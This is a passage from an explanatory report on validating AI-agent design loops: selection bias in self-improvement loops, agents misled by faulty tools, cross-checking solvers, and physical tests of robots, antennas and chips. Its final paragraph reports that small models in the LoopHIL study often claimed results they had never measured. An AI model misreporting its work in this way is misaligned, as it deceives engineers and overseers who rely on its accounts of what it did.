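Random noise can also make one design score higher than another, and a search then tends to select the lucky one. Suppose a loop tests fifteen equally good designs whose scores have normally distributed noise. The best score will exceed its design's true score by about 1.74 standard deviations on average, compared with about 1.03 if the loop tests four designs.

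The bias is smaller when the designs really differ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that, for fresh and independent noise, reduces to

average overstatement = κ e² / √(s² + e²)

Here *e* is the standard deviation of the noise, *s* is the standard deviation of the real differences between designs, and κ is a factor that depends on the number of designs (1.74 for fifteen). The best of fifteen scores overstates its design's quality by 1.23*e* if the real differences are as large as the noise, and by 0.55*e* if they are three times as large.

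The stent's rebuild noise was about 0.0015, so even if all fifteen designs had been equally good, the bias would have been only about 0.0026. That is a twentieth of Astra's total gain, so noise can't explain the improvement.

Hu and Tang measured the bias in loops where small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 questions in the set, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not reliably produce better final instructions. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the bias on average, but a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

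In a simulation loop, the equivalent is to rerun the winning design with new random seeds or a new mesh. The starting design needs a rerun too, because the reported gain is the difference between their scores. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a study of automatically searched reward functions, rerunning the finalists on fresh seeds changed which search method looked better. The best candidate from CMA-ES had originally scored 0.707 and the best from random search 0.610. In the rerun, all three CMA-ES finalists scored 0.096 to 0.179 lower, and the random-search finalists came out slightly ahead.

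Selection bias can't be the whole explanation, because it should have lowered the random-search finalists' scores too, and all three rose. The new seeds may have suited those finalists better. Scoring both sets of finalists on several new groups of seeds would help separate the two effects.

Fresh seeds also can't remove errors that a simulator repeats every time. If a simulator always scores thin-walled designs too highly, a search will drift towards thin walls for much the same reason that it favours lucky scores, and every rerun will repeat the error. Finding such an error requires evidence from outside that simulator.

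### When nearly every result is false

If a simulator is bad enough, a model might do better with no results at all. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, using tools simpler than a physics simulator. Their agents used a search tool to answer questions or a calculator to solve arithmetic problems. The tool returned true results, unrelated or wrong results, or nothing useful, while the prompt and the number of allowed steps stayed the same.

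| Task | Model | True results | No results | False results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Questions that need several facts | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Checking whether a claim is true | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic with a calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 52 | 14 |

*Scores out of 100. The first two rows measure word overlap with the correct answer, the others the share of correct answers.*

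In every case, false results did far more damage than missing ones. The calculator most closely resembles a faulty simulator. It shifted whole-number answers by about 10% and gave the same wrong answer each time the agent entered the same calculation, so repeating it would not have exposed the fault.

Qwen2.5-7B recovered most of the loss when only the first search was misleading and later ones returned true results. It scored 39.1, compared with 44.8 when all results were true. GPT-4o also handled a single false result well. But a simulator with a built-in error repeats it on every call, so the correction has to come from outside the loop.

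Warning the agents that the tool might be unreliable helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B often sounded more uncertain when the results were false but still followed them. Rejecting suspicious results also had a limited effect, because an agent that rejects a result still needs another way to find the answer. Similarly, an engineer who stops trusting a drag simulation needs another way to estimate the drag.

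These were small or old models, and the arithmetic test was only a pilot with 100 problems. Newer models may be less affected by wrong results. In the gene experiments described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found only about a tenth fewer hits with shuffled results than with none. All thirteen of Hwang and colleagues' models did better with the flawed simulator than without it, but its recommendation was right in half of the problems, whereas almost everything that Zhang and colleagues' faulty tools returned was wrong. A simulator with one serious omission is probably more like Hwang and colleagues' simulator.

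### A second solver or a more detailed model

Solving the same problem with independent code can reveal programming mistakes. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) rebuilt two structural problems with a separate finite element library, and the stiffness results agreed with the original solver's to better than one part in a billion. The paper presents this as a test of how the program assembles its equations and boundary conditions, not as evidence that a real structure would behave the same way.

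Two solvers can also disagree even when neither has a programming mistake. In *An LLM-Orchestrated Agent for Directional-Coupler Design*, Biswas, De and Islam (2026) designed an optical coupler, in which two channels run side by side and light leaks from one into the other. They wanted half of the light to cross over. One solver calculated how strongly the channels interact, and the agent's code used this to set their length. A second solver then simulated light passing through the finished design, and 79% crossed over.

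The discrepancy came mainly from the layout of the second simulation, where the channels ran side by side for about 2.8 micrometres more than the design length. Shortening the coupler to compensate brought the share to 49.8%, but a real chip whose channels approach each other differently would need a different correction. Both solvers also model the chip in two dimensions, so their agreement can't test that simplification. Biswas and colleagues say that 49.8% is not a prediction for a manufactured device.

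A more detailed model can test a simplification that two similar solvers share. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 design a circuit that converts an analogue signal into digital numbers. The main requirement was a signal at least 60 decibels (dB) above noise and distortion. The wires on a chip interfere with one another, so engineers calculate this interference from the finished layout and simulate the circuit again with it included.

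The converter scored 66.99 dB in this second simulation, comfortably meeting the requirement. But the software had treated interference between signal wires as if each wire interacted only with the ground. When the simulation included the interference properly, the score fell to 57.67 dB and the design failed. A separate supervising agent helped uncover the error by recalculating the results. Sonnet then traced the loss to uneven wiring and rearranged the layout, and the final version scored 63.71 dB. Yoshioka did not have the chip made, and even the better simulation left out random noise and small differences between components.

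The detailed model is worth running on the closest rival as well as the winner, because the choice depends on the difference between them. Steglich ran the stent's full simulation on both the original design and one of Astra's, and needed both results to see how much of the improvement remained after crimping.

### Robots on a real obstacle course

Physical tests include the effects that simulators leave out. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a stock of toy-like building bricks, motors and one custom printed part, and asked for robots that could cross obstacles such as steps, a gap or a rope. The researchers first simulated designs using public data on the parts, then built all fifteen that passed. None crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears slid out of contact.

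Claude Opus 5.5 then improved the simulator. It asked the researchers for bench measurements. One showed that a friction pin held only 4.5 newton-millimetres, not the assumed 24.5. It also compared videos of real runs with their simulations and added missing effects, such as joints that peel apart and a battery voltage that drops under load. The researchers set some videos aside to check the changes.

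With the improved simulator, 66% of the new designs that passed in simulation also crossed the real course. The share fell from 77% at the easiest of three levels to 68% at the middle level and 42% at the hardest, probably because harder obstacles leave less margin for error. A robot counted as successful if it crossed in any of up to three tries, so these figures are somewhat generous.

For the two easier levels, Nehme and colleagues sent each of the 18 failures back to the agent that had designed the robot, with videos of the real run. The agent could make a small change to its copy of the simulator, but only if the failed robot then failed in simulation too. After a video showed its robot's spoked wheels spinning against a ridge, Opus lowered the simulated friction there from 0.39 to 0.30. When the cause was unclear, the agent could give a range of possible values. Each redesign had to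 pass at least three of five simulations with varied settings before the researchers built it.

After one round, only five of the 18 failures remained, and the success rate at these levels rose from 73% to 93%. This shows that agents can learn from a physical failure, but it is weaker evidence that their simulators became more accurate. Changing the friction in a simulator may reproduce a failure that was really caused by a weak motor. Nehme and colleagues did not test the corrections on other robots, and they attribute the gain mainly to the redesigns. The agents were also retrying the same course, so the 93% doesn't predict how a new design would do.

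The simulator sometimes underestimated what a robot could do. Each agent also designed one robot for all ten obstacles, and the researchers tested it on every course. The robots from Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol each crossed five obstacles in simulation and six in reality. For the other tasks, the researchers built only designs that had passed in simulation, so the results, as in most design loops, don't show how many good designs the simulator rejected.

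Physical testing is also slow. The researchers estimate that building and testing 135 robots took about 240 hours. The agents ran more than 16,000 simulations during the same project.

### Predicted and measured values

Passing an obstacle course doesn't show how closely the simulation matched reality, and some published designs have no measurements at all. In *From Prompt to Prototype*, Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Fable 5 designed a satellite-navigation antenna with its amplifier in about two hours. The design met every specification in simulation, but they had not yet built it. Chen and colleagues built three of their flexible robots, which performed their tasks, but compared the movements with the simulation only by eye. They also warn that many of their simulated designs could not be built, because simulated tendons could pass through parts of the robot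 and simulated motors could be more powerful for their size than almost any real one.

Better numbers are available for designs made by automated methods that don't use a language model. *Interpretable Geometry Sensitivity for Inverse Design of Integrated Photonics* (2025) reports simulated and measured losses for one such design, an optical chip.

| Wavelength | Simulated loss | Measured loss | Light transmitted, simulated | Light transmitted, measured |
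|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,550 nm | 0.812 dB | 0.595 dB | 83% | 87% |
| 1,310 nm | 0.340 dB | 2.906 dB | 92% | 51% |

At 1,550 nm the chip did slightly better than predicted. At 1,310 nm it lost almost half of the light, and a loop that used the simulated values would have picked the wrong wavelength as the chip's best. The simulation did correctly rank the chip's regions by sensitivity. When the researchers made chips with deliberate changes in different regions, changes to the regions ranked most sensitive caused the largest extra losses. The simulated values were too small at the worst spots, partly because the simulation left out some reflections.

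Other predictions are much more accurate. *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) reports measurements of physical antennas designed to work at 6 GHz. The three single-band antennas resonated close to that frequency, and their radiation patterns were measured at 5.99, 6.01 and 6.02 GHz. Close agreement for one kind of device is weak evidence about another, so each new kind of design needs its own measurements.

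Physical measurements have errors too. At 1,310 nm, one of the altered optical chips appeared to lose slightly less light than the unaltered one, which the study attributes to measurement uncertainty. If a language model reports the measurements, someone also has to check that it took them. *LoopHIL* (2026) describes a system that lets agents program and test real wireless devices. Agents completed 79% of their tasks with it and 54% without it, but small models often reported results they had never measured, so the study considers independent checks against the hardware essential.
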